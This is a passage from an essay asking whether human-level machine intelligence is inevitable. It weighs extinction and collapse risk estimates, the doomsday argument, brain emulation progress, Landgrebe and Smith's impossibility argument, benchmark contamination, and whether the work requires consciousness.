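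Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers. This may encourage care, but it measures how well people predict other forecasters rather than the future. Those who predicted the answers best gave lower estimates of the risk. The experts may also have been an unusual group, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about extinction is common in that movement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that could be scored by mid-2025. Their records so far therefore give no reason to prefer the 1% estimate to the 6% one.

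New dangers have also become known since Ord and the forecasters gave their figures. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in all existing life. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, the biologists think such bacteria would probably resist predators and get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

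### Why AI drops out of the count

All these totals include extinction caused by AI. Most of that risk has to be subtracted when judging whether human-level machine intelligence is inevitable, because a human-level machine that killed everyone would already have been built.

Some AI disasters should stay in the count because AI could cause them without being HLMI. A chatbot well below human level might help a terrorist design a virus, or a faulty military system might start a nuclear war. Even a machine that deliberately wiped out humanity would not be HLMI if it could not also do other human work, such as wiring a house. Still, the forecasters seem to have had very capable machines in mind. During the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey gave a median risk of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When the survey asked them to assume that AGI had arisen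 by 2070, their median was 1%.

Excluding AI cuts the totals roughly in half. Ord's other risks combine to about 8.7% per century if treated as independent. In the tournament, subtracting the median estimates for AI leaves about 0.6% by 2100 for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts, though these figures are rough because medians do not strictly subtract. The superforecasters' separate estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and natural events add up to only 0.09%, which suggests either that their totals included causes they weren't asked about or that their answers were inconsistent.

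Ord's 8.7% is probably too high for this purpose, because it includes permanent dystopias. A worldwide tyranny might ban human-level machines, or it might want them as guards and informers.

### How the answer format changed the estimate

The institute also asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, it gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answer fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

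The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, thinks the cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers come to mind first. People mostly use percentages for fairly likely events, such as rain or an election win, and "1 in X" for lotteries. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. titotal points out that at least one of the two medians must be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and perhaps both are.

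Comparison with other mammals suggests that 1 in 15 million is too low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list estimates of mammal extinction rates ranging from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species per year. At those rates, a species' chance of dying out in the 77 years to 2100 is between about 1 in 560,000 and 1 in 7,200. People who answered 1 in 15 million were therefore implying that humans, even with nuclear weapons, are at least 26 times as safe as an ordinary mammal species. That is possible, because humans live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, but few of the respondents can have had good grounds for believing it.

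Very low estimates need especially strong support, for a reason that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain. A calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Suppose someone calculates a risk of 1 in 15 million and is 99% sure of the reasoning, but thinks the risk would be 1% if the reasoning were wrong. The possible error alone contributes

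0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000,

which is 1,500 times the calculated figure.

It is less clear whether experts are as easily swayed. In a comment on the institute's announcement, a staff member guessed that the format affected the tournament less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still be a factor of 750. In a reply to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a researcher who co-wrote the institute's later survey of AI experts says the institute is now testing its expert panel for such effects.

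The experiment is a good reason to distrust the public's figures altogether and to treat the experts' as rough guesses, but it matters less for the chance of survival. A fall in risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million raises the chance that humanity is still here in 2100 by five percentage points, from 95% to nearly 100%. If the public's figures are too high, human-level machine intelligence is a little more likely to arrive than they suggest. An error could change the answer much only if it made a large risk look small.

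### Recovery after a collapse

Estimates of permanent collapse are harder to find. Ord includes it in his totals but doesn't give it a separate figure, and the tournament's organisers asked instead about extinction and about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. With the risk from AI subtracted, both groups' answers imply a roughly 7% or 8% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100. If one in 20 of these catastrophes led to permanent collapse, the risk of "never" would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. If half of them did, it would rise by nearly 4 points, which is more than the experts' figure for extinction without AI.

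A nuclear war between the United States and Russia would probably leave many survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one estimate that such a war could kill over 5 billion people, mostly through famine, while another team of modellers expects much less soot in the atmosphere and milder effects. Even the first estimate leaves around 3 billion people alive, roughly the world's population in 1960, when AI research had already begun.

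The survivors would also have a great advantage over the people who first industrialised. They would know that engines, vaccines and computers are possible, and many would have seen them working. Libraries and half-ruined factories would help them rebuild. They would not need to hurry. Farming began about 10,000 years before the first steam engines, and if rebuilding took as long, the risk of natural extinction over that period would be at most about 11%, using the likely upper limit of 1 in 87,000 a year. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently, which suggests that inventing it does not take extraordinary luck.

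Industrialisation is less reassuring because it started only once and then spread. We cannot infer much from its having happened, since a civilisation that never industrialised would not be asking about machine intelligence. Rome and imperial China were rich and inventive for centuries without industrialising.

A second industrial revolution would also have less fuel. Early steam engines burned coal from shallow seams, and miners have since taken much of the coal that is easiest to reach. Without cheap fuel, survivors might get stuck with 18th-century technology. But a lot of coal is still close enough to the surface for open-pit mining, Brazil makes some of its iron with charcoal, and hydroelectric dams need no fuel. Ruined cities would contain more refined steel and copper than any earlier society had. Scarce fuel therefore seems more likely to slow recovery than to prevent it.

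Rebuilding advanced computing would be harder than rebuilding railways. A single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on suppliers in many countries. Much of the necessary skill is in the heads of specialists, and digital records decay within decades if nobody maintains them. A pandemic could do particular damage because it would kill the specialists, even though it would leave their equipment intact. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a scenario in which an engineered disease spreads without symptoms to most of humanity before anyone notices. Survivors might need many generations to relearn what was lost, though nothing suggests that they never could.

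A civilisation that recovers can collapse again. Let p be the chance that a technical civilisation builds human-level machines before it collapses, and r the chance that it recovers after a collapse. If both stay the same each time, the chance A that the machines ever arrive satisfies

A = p + (1 − p) × r × A, so A = p / (1 − (1 − p) × r).

With p at 50% and r at 90%, A is 91%. Repeated collapses therefore need not prevent success, because each recovery brings another attempt. If p is only 10% and r stays at 90%, A falls to 53%. In the first example, if the first recovery used up the remaining fuel and made a second impossible, A would be 73% instead of 91%.

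### The doomsday argument

Another argument for pessimism uses no facts about weapons or volcanoes. Brandon Carter, the physicist who studied the timing of human evolution, devised the doomsday argument, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. It runs as follows:

1. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far, so you are somewhere around number 100 billion.
2. Suppose for simplicity that humanity will end either early, after 200 billion births, or late, after 200 trillion.
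3. Reason as if you were a random member of everyone who will ever live, as the Self-Sampling Assumption recommends. You then had a 1 in 200 billion chance of your particular number if humanity ends early, and a 1 in 200 trillion chance if it ends late.
4. Your number is therefore 1,000 times as probable if humanity ends early.
5. If you began with a 1% chance of an early end, the odds change from 1 to 99 into 1,000 to 99, and the chance rises to 91%.

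The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a related argument in 1993. He assumed that we are at a random point in humanity's lifetime. There is then a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of it, so the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For a species 200,000 years old, that means between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. More generally, the chance that something which has lasted T years ends within the next t years is

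t / (T + t),

which has the same form as Laplace's rule. The chance that humanity ends within 1,000 years is then only 0.5%.

But one can also apply Gott's reasoning to births instead of years. At the present rate of about 130 million a year, the next 1,000 years would add 130 billion births to the 100 billion so far. The formula then gives a chance of 130 / 230, or 57%, that humanity ends within that time, compared with 0.5% when counting years. Because the result depends so heavily on which unit is counted, the argument is a poor basis for a forecast.

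The main reply to Carter and Leslie relies on the Self-Indication Assumption. If humanity ends late rather than early, 1,000 times as many people exist, so on this assumption your existence multiplies the odds of a late end by 1,000. Your birth number then divides those odds by 1,000. The two effects cancel, as they did in the coin-toss example, and the chance of an early end returns to 1%.

People who think human-level machine intelligence is inevitable can dismiss the doomsday argument and also claim that intelligence was easy to evolve if they accept the Self-Indication Assumption, but that assumption has other, odd consequences. If they reject it, they need another answer to the doomsday argument, and evolution gives their view only moderate support. Even if the doomsday argument is sound, it shows only that few people remain to be born. If that were because machines had replaced us,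 human-level machine intelligence would have arrived.

### A wait of decades and a wait of centuries

A risk r per century corresponds to a constant yearly rate of

1 − (1 − r)^(1/100).

Ord's 8.7% becomes 0.091% a year, or about 1 in 1,100. The tournament forecasts cover the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, so their exponent is 1/78. Suppose first that human-level machines are 30 years away, close to the late 2050s date implied by the 2026 expert panel, and then that they are 1,000 years away.

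| Estimate, without AI | Yearly rate | Risk over 30 years | Risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, likely upper limit | 0.001% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.008% | 0.2% | 7.7% |
| Extinction, experts | 0.039% | 1.2% | 32% |
| Existential catastrophe, Ord | 0.091% | 2.7% | 60% |

Even on Ord's figures, the risk that technical civilisation won't last long enough is only 2.7% if the wait is 30 years. As long as the risk is small, it grows almost in proportion to the wait, and it reaches 24% at 300 years. The differences between forecasters hardly matter for a short wait, but over 1,000 years they disagree about whether civilisation will probably survive.

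The 1,000-year column assumes that the rates stay constant, and almost nobody has tried to forecast that far ahead. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* did ask 395 Americans about periods of up to 500 years. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. The last estimate is equivalent to about 0.045% a year, which is close to the experts' rate. However, it includes the risk from AI, and the graduates gave very different answers to this kind of percentage question when it was put in another format.

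Ord expects the dangerous period to last no more than a few centuries, because humanity will either learn to control its new powers or destroy itself with them. If his yearly rate halved every century, the rates for all future centuries would add up to about 0.18, twice the first century's total. The risk over an endless wait would then be 1 − e^(−0.18), or about 17%.

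## Whether the brain must be understood first

A civilisation that survives for thousands of years could still fail to build human-level machines if the task is beyond it. One common reason for thinking that it might be is the following argument:

1. People cannot build what they do not understand.
2. Human intelligence comes from the brain, and people may never understand how the brain produces it.
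3. So people may never build human-level machines.

If we must understand the brain before we can build human-level machine intelligence, and we may never understand it, then such intelligence may not be inevitable even if science continues for ever. It is plausible that we may never understand the brain, because neuroscientists cannot yet fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion. The claim that we must understand the brain first is much weaker.

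### Building without understanding

Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. They only needed to know which steps led to good beer. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes a similar remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

Evolution involves no understanding, yet it produced human brains without a blueprint. Kerstjens and Zador point out in *Could a computer scientist build a brain?* that a genome can hold only about one gigabyte of instructions, far too little to list a brain's connections. If each of 86 billion neurons has 3,000 connections, even one bit per connection would take about 32,000 gigabytes. The genome must instead contain something more like a procedure for growing a brain.

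Neural networks also come out of a procedure, training. Rapaport lists the "black box" problem, that their makers cannot explain them, among the unsolved problems of AI. Nobody at OpenAI had to design the notation that Astra used to keep track of the ARC-AGI-3 games. People can build a machine that has an ability without first understanding that ability, as they did with today's language models.

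So the first premise is false as a general rule. But that doesn't mean training can produce anything. Engineers understand the training procedure, even if they don't understand the network it produces, and the procedure works only if small changes can bring measurable improvements. Brewers could improve their beer by tasting it, but that kind of trial and error would not have produced a nuclear reactor. A defender of the argument could therefore adopt a weaker premise, that trial and error will take machines part of the way to human-level intelligence and the rest will require knowledge of how the brain does it.

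That may be true, but the knowledge required could be modest. Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who notes that a hot-air balloonist doesn't need a description of every atom in the balloon. Engineers might likewise need a few principles of learning or memory rather than a complete theory of the brain. Missing knowledge would rule out human-level machines forever only if it were both essential and impossible to obtain, and nobody has identified any such knowledge.

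### How to copy a brain

Whole brain emulation is another way to avoid having to understand thought. You can photocopy a page in a language you can't read, as long as the copier reproduces the ink. Similarly, engineers who copied every relevant part of a brain might get a working copy without knowing how the whole brain works. They would still have to know which parts are relevant and how those parts behave.

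*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which need only reproduce the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If you asked it about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably make up a plausible story. An emulation of the diarist would either remember the event or say that it didn't.

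To make an emulation, researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal, using electrodes or proteins that glow when a neuron is active. They then preserve the dead animal's brain and cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs each slice, software traces the neurons from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram that shows which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.

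Next, programmers represent each neuron by equations. In a common simple model, the voltage V of a neuron obeys

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

where V₀ is the resting voltage, τ determines how quickly the voltage returns to it, and I is the input from other neurons. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back. The wiring diagram helps to determine I. If neuron 1 has A synapses onto neuron 2, each firing of neuron 1 changes the input to neuron 2 by

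k · A

where k is a constant and A counts as negative if neuron 1 inhibits neuron 2. For example, if one neuron excites a cell through 30 synapses and another inhibits it through 10, and both fire together, the net effect is 20k.

Finally, the researchers check the model. They can test whether it predicts recordings they did not use to build it, or connect it to a virtual body and compare the body's movements with the animal's. They can also switch off the same neuron in the model and the animal, and see whether both change in the same way.

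### From worms to people

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete | Crawling and basic sensing |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Parts of vision, feeding, grooming and walking |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | Every neuron in simplified form, with mostly guessed wiring |

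The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long. John White and his colleagues published a wiring diagram of its nervous system in 1986, after about 15 years of work. Forty years later, nobody has fully emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a community project started in 2011, has a virtual worm that crawls, but its neurons send signals to its body without receiving any back. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, has basic senses and moves in a realistic zigzag. A real worm also sleeps, searches for food and learns to avoid smells that it associates with harm.

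The failure to emulate the worm's 302 neurons in forty years is good evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough, but weak evidence that emulating the human brain's 86 billion is impossible. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons blames a lack of data, since a single chip from the 1980s could already run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. White's diagram combined parts of several worms and contained no information about activity. Even today, the best recordings cover only about half of the neurons, for a few minutes, in worms that researchers hold still, because a crawling worm twists too fast for software to track every cell. The field is also tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

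A wiring diagram gives the number of synapses between two neurons but leaves out the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Most diagrams also contain little information about which chemicals and receptors the synapses use. Some signals do not pass through synapses. When one team stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs, the signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, because some of the chemicals that carry them spread outside the synapses. A diagram also records the connections at a single moment, so it can't show how experience will change them. Zanichelli and colleagues say that it is still unclear which of these details an emulation needs.

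A model of the fruit fly brain suggests that some biological details may not matter for simple behaviour. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues modelled the whole brain, giving every neuron the same electrical properties and using one constant for every connection, which they found by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the resulting activity was reasonably close to recordings from real flies. But Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silenced so that it would not interfere with feeding, and that the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

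In 2026, Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, went further and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, releasing a video of a virtual fly walking under the control of a fly connectome. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) responded in *The digital sphinx* with a deliberately absurd model. They connected the worm's wiring diagram to a virtual fly body and randomly assigned signals from the legs to the worm's sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly wired network would have worked just as well as the worm's, because the added network did all the learning.

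Shiu conceded that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy", according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The digital sphinx shows that realistic behaviour is poor evidence that a model works as the animal does. A useful test for any model in which a connectome drives a virtual body is whether it outperforms one with random wiring. This test applies, for example, to the model in Jin, Zhu and colleagues' *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026).

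In September 2026 researchers published a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map yet, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. It includes over 166,000 neurons. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that programmers soon had it playing video games. Mineault examined several of these demonstrations and found that most did not use the map to turn what the fly sensed into what it did. The programmer behind one, in which the fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, admitted that it had learned only one track and could not handle others.

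Researchers presented a more careful model at a neuroscience conference in November. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that they linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to neurons as well. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord were active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons also made the virtual fly turn. This is much better evidence than a realistic walk, because the model matched some of what happens inside the animal.

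Mapping a mouse or human brain is mainly a problem of scale. Researchers have mapped one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and are still correcting the map. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that mapping the whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Schons thinks recent inventions could reduce the total to about $100 million. One is a Google program that reduces the correction work about 80-fold. Another is a technique that swells brain tissue to as much as twenty times its size, so that researchers can see the synapses with ordinary light microscopes.

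Recording activity is harder because the animal has to be alive. The best optical methods record about a million neurons 20 times a second. Recording all 86 billion human neurons 200 times a second would take 860,000 times as many readings, and most of those neurons lie too deep for light to reach. Researchers would therefore have to work out how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

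Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation took about ten hours to run five minutes of brain activity. The team also had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual neurons.

If someone first emulates a small animal such as a fly, Schons expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Schons calls these figures optimistic and says that the human brain could easily take another 20 to 50 years. That would still be before 2100, though the record of worm emulation suggests that even the later date is uncertain. The first human emulation would probably combine data from many brains, so it would not be a copy of a particular person, but it could still do human work.

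Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help them understand brains, as The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports. This disagreement hardly matters for building human-level machines, because a model that responded to every situation as a human brain does could do a person's cognitive work even if nobody could explain how.

### The claim of mathematical impossibility

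Landgrebe and Smith think that no version of this project can succeed. They argued in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, that human-level machines are mathematically impossible, and they defended the claim in their paper of October 2026. In outline, the argument is:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software.
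3. To do that, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. So human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. A complex system keeps evolving and exchanging energy with its surroundings. Its parts affect one another, its behaviour depends on context, and it has no fixed set of possible states. A watch is complicated but not complex in this sense, and engineers can write equations that capture how it behaves. Turbulent water is one of their simplest examples of a complex system, and brains and conversations are much harder ones.

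The mathematical core of the argument is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel cases, so you can learn about either from the other. Their example of a process where this fails comes from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many gamblers grows by 5% a round, since

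(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05.

But a single gambler who plays for a long time will win about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her typical growth factor per round is therefore

√0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5%. If many people each start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their average wealth should be about $13,150, but the typical player will have 52 cents. Only about 14% of players will finish ahead, and a few enormous winners account for the high average.

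Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training reduces a network's average error on examples from one distribution, but people then use the network on cases from another. A small error on the first guarantees a small error on the second only if the two distributions are the same. A program trained on a restaurant's bookings from 2015 to 2019 would have been little use in April 2020. Landgrebe and Smith believe that human life constantly produces such new situations, so no sample of the past can ever be adequate.

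The gamble does not support this conclusion on its own. Although it is non-ergodic, we can use simple mathematics to calculate the chance of every possible result after any number of rounds. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, so non-ergodicity cannot be the reason those systems are impossible to model. They need the stronger claim that brains and societies lack lasting patterns that a model could capture. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a model will fail. A doctor who trained in 1995 has no guarantee that her knowledge will apply to this year's patients, but it mostly does.

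They answer that the human brain can respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. But they are also strict materialists, who do not think anything non-physical is involved. So they accept that a physical system can cope with a non-ergodic world, and deny only that people could ever make an artificial system that can.

Landgrebe and Smith give similar answers to two theoretical arguments for AI. The first relies on the universal approximation theorem. According to the theorem, a large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as you like. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that this proves only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. They add that the theorem assumes a fixed function, and they doubt that intelligent behaviour is one.

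The second argument, from physics, is that a universal computer could in principle simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith are surely right that nobody will ever do this particle by particle, but the models of worms and flies simulate neurons and synapses instead.

### Whether a perfect model is necessary

Rapaport thinks the argument confuses two senses of "cannot": that nobody knows how to model complex systems, and that nobody ever could. Only the second would make human-level machines impossible. Mathematicians can prove this kind of impossibility. Alan Turing, for example, proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith say their claim is also mathematical, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. When they consider whether a mathematical revolution might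 solve the problem, they cite eminent physicists who thought it could not happen. Before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, experts might have said the same about the motion of the planets.

Rapaport's more important point is that a human-level machine does not need a perfect model of anything. In the book, Landgrebe and Smith object that any approximation of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". Suppose this is true of brains, and that an emulation starts with an error of one part in a million that doubles every second. After about 20 seconds, its activity will be quite different from the original brain's. But a stray molecule could have changed the original brain's activity just as much, and the person would have remained just as intelligent. The emulation has to think as well as a person does, which it can do without having the same thoughts as the original person.

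Rapaport argues that people also have to manage with very incomplete models of the world, because anyone who tried to take account of everything would never act. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but no human driver is that reliable. They also complain that a program with an inadequate model of language might answer a desperate cry for help with a routine question. A flustered person might do that too. If the program does it ten times as often, it is not at human level, but the problem is then a high error rate rather than a mathematical impossibility, and engineers can measure that rate and perhaps reduce it.

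The second premise, that engineers would have to emulate the human neurocognitive system, is also doubtful. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying the feathers and muscles of birds. Rapaport says that a machine only has to come within the range of human ability, by whatever means. He thinks language models only appear to understand what they write and expects engineers to need other methods as well, but those methods would not have to copy the brain either.

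Language is the best test of this premise, because Landgrebe and Smith treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. They also say in their book that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Companies have since trained networks on huge amounts of text, and one of these networks has passed Turing's test in short conversations. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that short conversations do not show mastery, and they now describe language models as partial models of a complex system. Still, these models can do far more than the book would lead a reader to expect, and their makers didn't need a model of the brain to build them.

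### Contaminated benchmarks and new theorems

Landgrebe and Smith suspect that much of this apparent ability comes from bad tests. If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the internet, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects this problem, called contamination, in every setting. In one experiment, researchers hid a wrong option from a multiple-choice question, and some commercial models could supply it, which would be hard to do if the question had not been in their training data.

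Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on it. Models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions, which strongly suggests that those solutions were in their training data. On SWE-bench Pro, a successor that used private code, leading models scored only about 23% at first, though its tasks were also longer and harder.

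OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. This finding is less helpful to sceptics, because some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, making the model look worse than it was. And since OpenAI chose problems that the model had trouble with, the proportion of flawed problems in the whole benchmark may be much lower.

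Companies can also influence a ranking without any leak. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They acknowledge that bad benchmarks weaken the evidence that machines have general abilities but do not show that machines lack them, let alone that they always will.

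Contamination cannot explain a new proof. No training data contained a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought since 1859 and which AI helped to find in November 2026. The models probably combined ideas from published papers, but human mathematicians do that too. Goodhart's law is also of little concern here, because a model trained to prove new theorems, with its proofs checked by computer, learns to do exactly that, whereas a model trained to do well on a multiple-choice test may be good only at the test.

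Landgrebe and Smith could accept all these proofs and keep their main thesis. Mathematics has fixed rules, so it falls under what they call logic systems, which they agree machines can handle. But they also predict that machines will fail on material their training data did not contain. Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 counts against this, although the rules of those games don't change either. A fairer test would be work in which the rules do change, such as running a shop. The AI shopkeeper in San Francisco did badly, but one early failure is weak evidence that no machine will ever succeed.

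## Whether intelligence requires consciousness

People who run shops or prove theorems are conscious while they do it, and nobody knows how their brains make them so. If the work cannot be done without experience, human-level machines may be permanently out of reach. The argument runs as follows:

1. A machine can do the full range of human cognitive work only if it is conscious.
2. Either no machine can be conscious, or a machine can be conscious only through a mechanism that people will never find.
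3. So people will never build human-level machines.

Both premises have to be true for the argument to work, as the four possible combinations show.

| | Machines can be conscious | Machines cannot be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **The work requires consciousness** | Human-level machines are possible and would be conscious | Human-level machines are impossible |
| **The work does not require consciousness** | Human-level machines are possible, conscious or not | Human-level machines are possible but would feel nothing |

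The first premise is true by definition if human-level intelligence includes consciousness, but it needs an argument if human-level intelligence is defined by the work a machine can do, as it is in HLMI.

### Whether a machine could be conscious

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive, so AI of the present kind is unlikely ever to be conscious. A computer program can do the same thing on different machines, but a brain has no such separation between program and machine, because its cells change as they work and must also keep themselves alive. Seth thinks experience is rooted in the brain's regulation of the body. If so, a computer might simulate a brain without feeling anything, just as it can simulate a storm without getting wet.

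Functionalists reply that consciousness depends on what the parts of a brain do, whatever they are made of. A program that simulates a storm produces no rain, but one that simulates a pocket calculator does add numbers. The dispute is over whether a program that simulates a brain would have experiences or only model them.

Chalmers has defended the functionalist answer with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so you behave as before. If your experience faded during the process, at some stage you would have only a faint headache but would sincerely complain of a terrible one, even though your reasoning was working perfectly. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he thinks the chips would preserve your experience.

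The thought experiment assumes that such chips are possible. Seth doubts this, partly because a neuron's activity is closely tied to its metabolism, and a chip that copied both might have to be rather like a living cell. But he doesn't claim to have proved that machines cannot be conscious, and he thinks conscious AI becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

If functionalism is right, engineers might build a conscious machine without understanding how consciousness arises. They would build the functions the machine needed for its work, and experience would come with them, perhaps without anyone noticing. The philosopher Colin McGinn has argued that human minds may never be able to grasp how brains produce experience, much as a dog cannot grasp algebra. Even if he is right, people might still make a conscious machine by accident.

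Experiments have not yet shown which theory of consciousness is correct, and two of the leading theories have different implications for machines. According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised unconscious processes, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to them all. A computer could in principle do the same. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a single whole. An ordinary computer has very little of this integration, whatever program it runs.

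The Cogitate Consortium (2025) compared the two theories in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on the experiment, what each theory predicted and how to interpret the results. They showed 256 people clearly visible pictures, such as faces and letters, for different lengths of time while recording brain activity with scanners and, in some patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

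Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as the picture was visible. Some of these areas did stay active for the right length of time, but they did not stay synchronised. Supporters of the workspace theory predicted a burst of activity involving the front of the brain when the picture appeared, and another when it vanished. The second burst was mostly absent, and the front of the brain carried some information about what people saw, but less than the theory required.

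Both theories therefore failed important predictions, and neither can settle whether machines can be conscious. Even if one had clearly won, results about where and when human brains respond to pictures may not apply to silicon. The second premise could be true, so the argument depends on whether human-level work requires consciousness.

### Doing the work without the experience

Several of the best-known objections to the idea of conscious machines assume that a machine could behave intelligently without being conscious. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters and copies out the answers the rules prescribe. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, even though he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes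 that running a program is not enough for understanding.

The philosopher Ned Block had proposed a similar case in 1978. In it, a billion people each do the job of one part of a brain, exchanging signals by radio, and together they control an artificial body just as a brain would. Block doubts that the whole arrangement would feel anything.

Critics dispute both conclusions. One common reply to Searle is that the man is only a component, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes might understand Chinese. But both thought experiments assume that the system performs as well as a person. If Searle is right, the room answers every question without understanding Chinese. The thought experiments therefore cannot show that machines will fail at human work, even if they show that machines lack minds.

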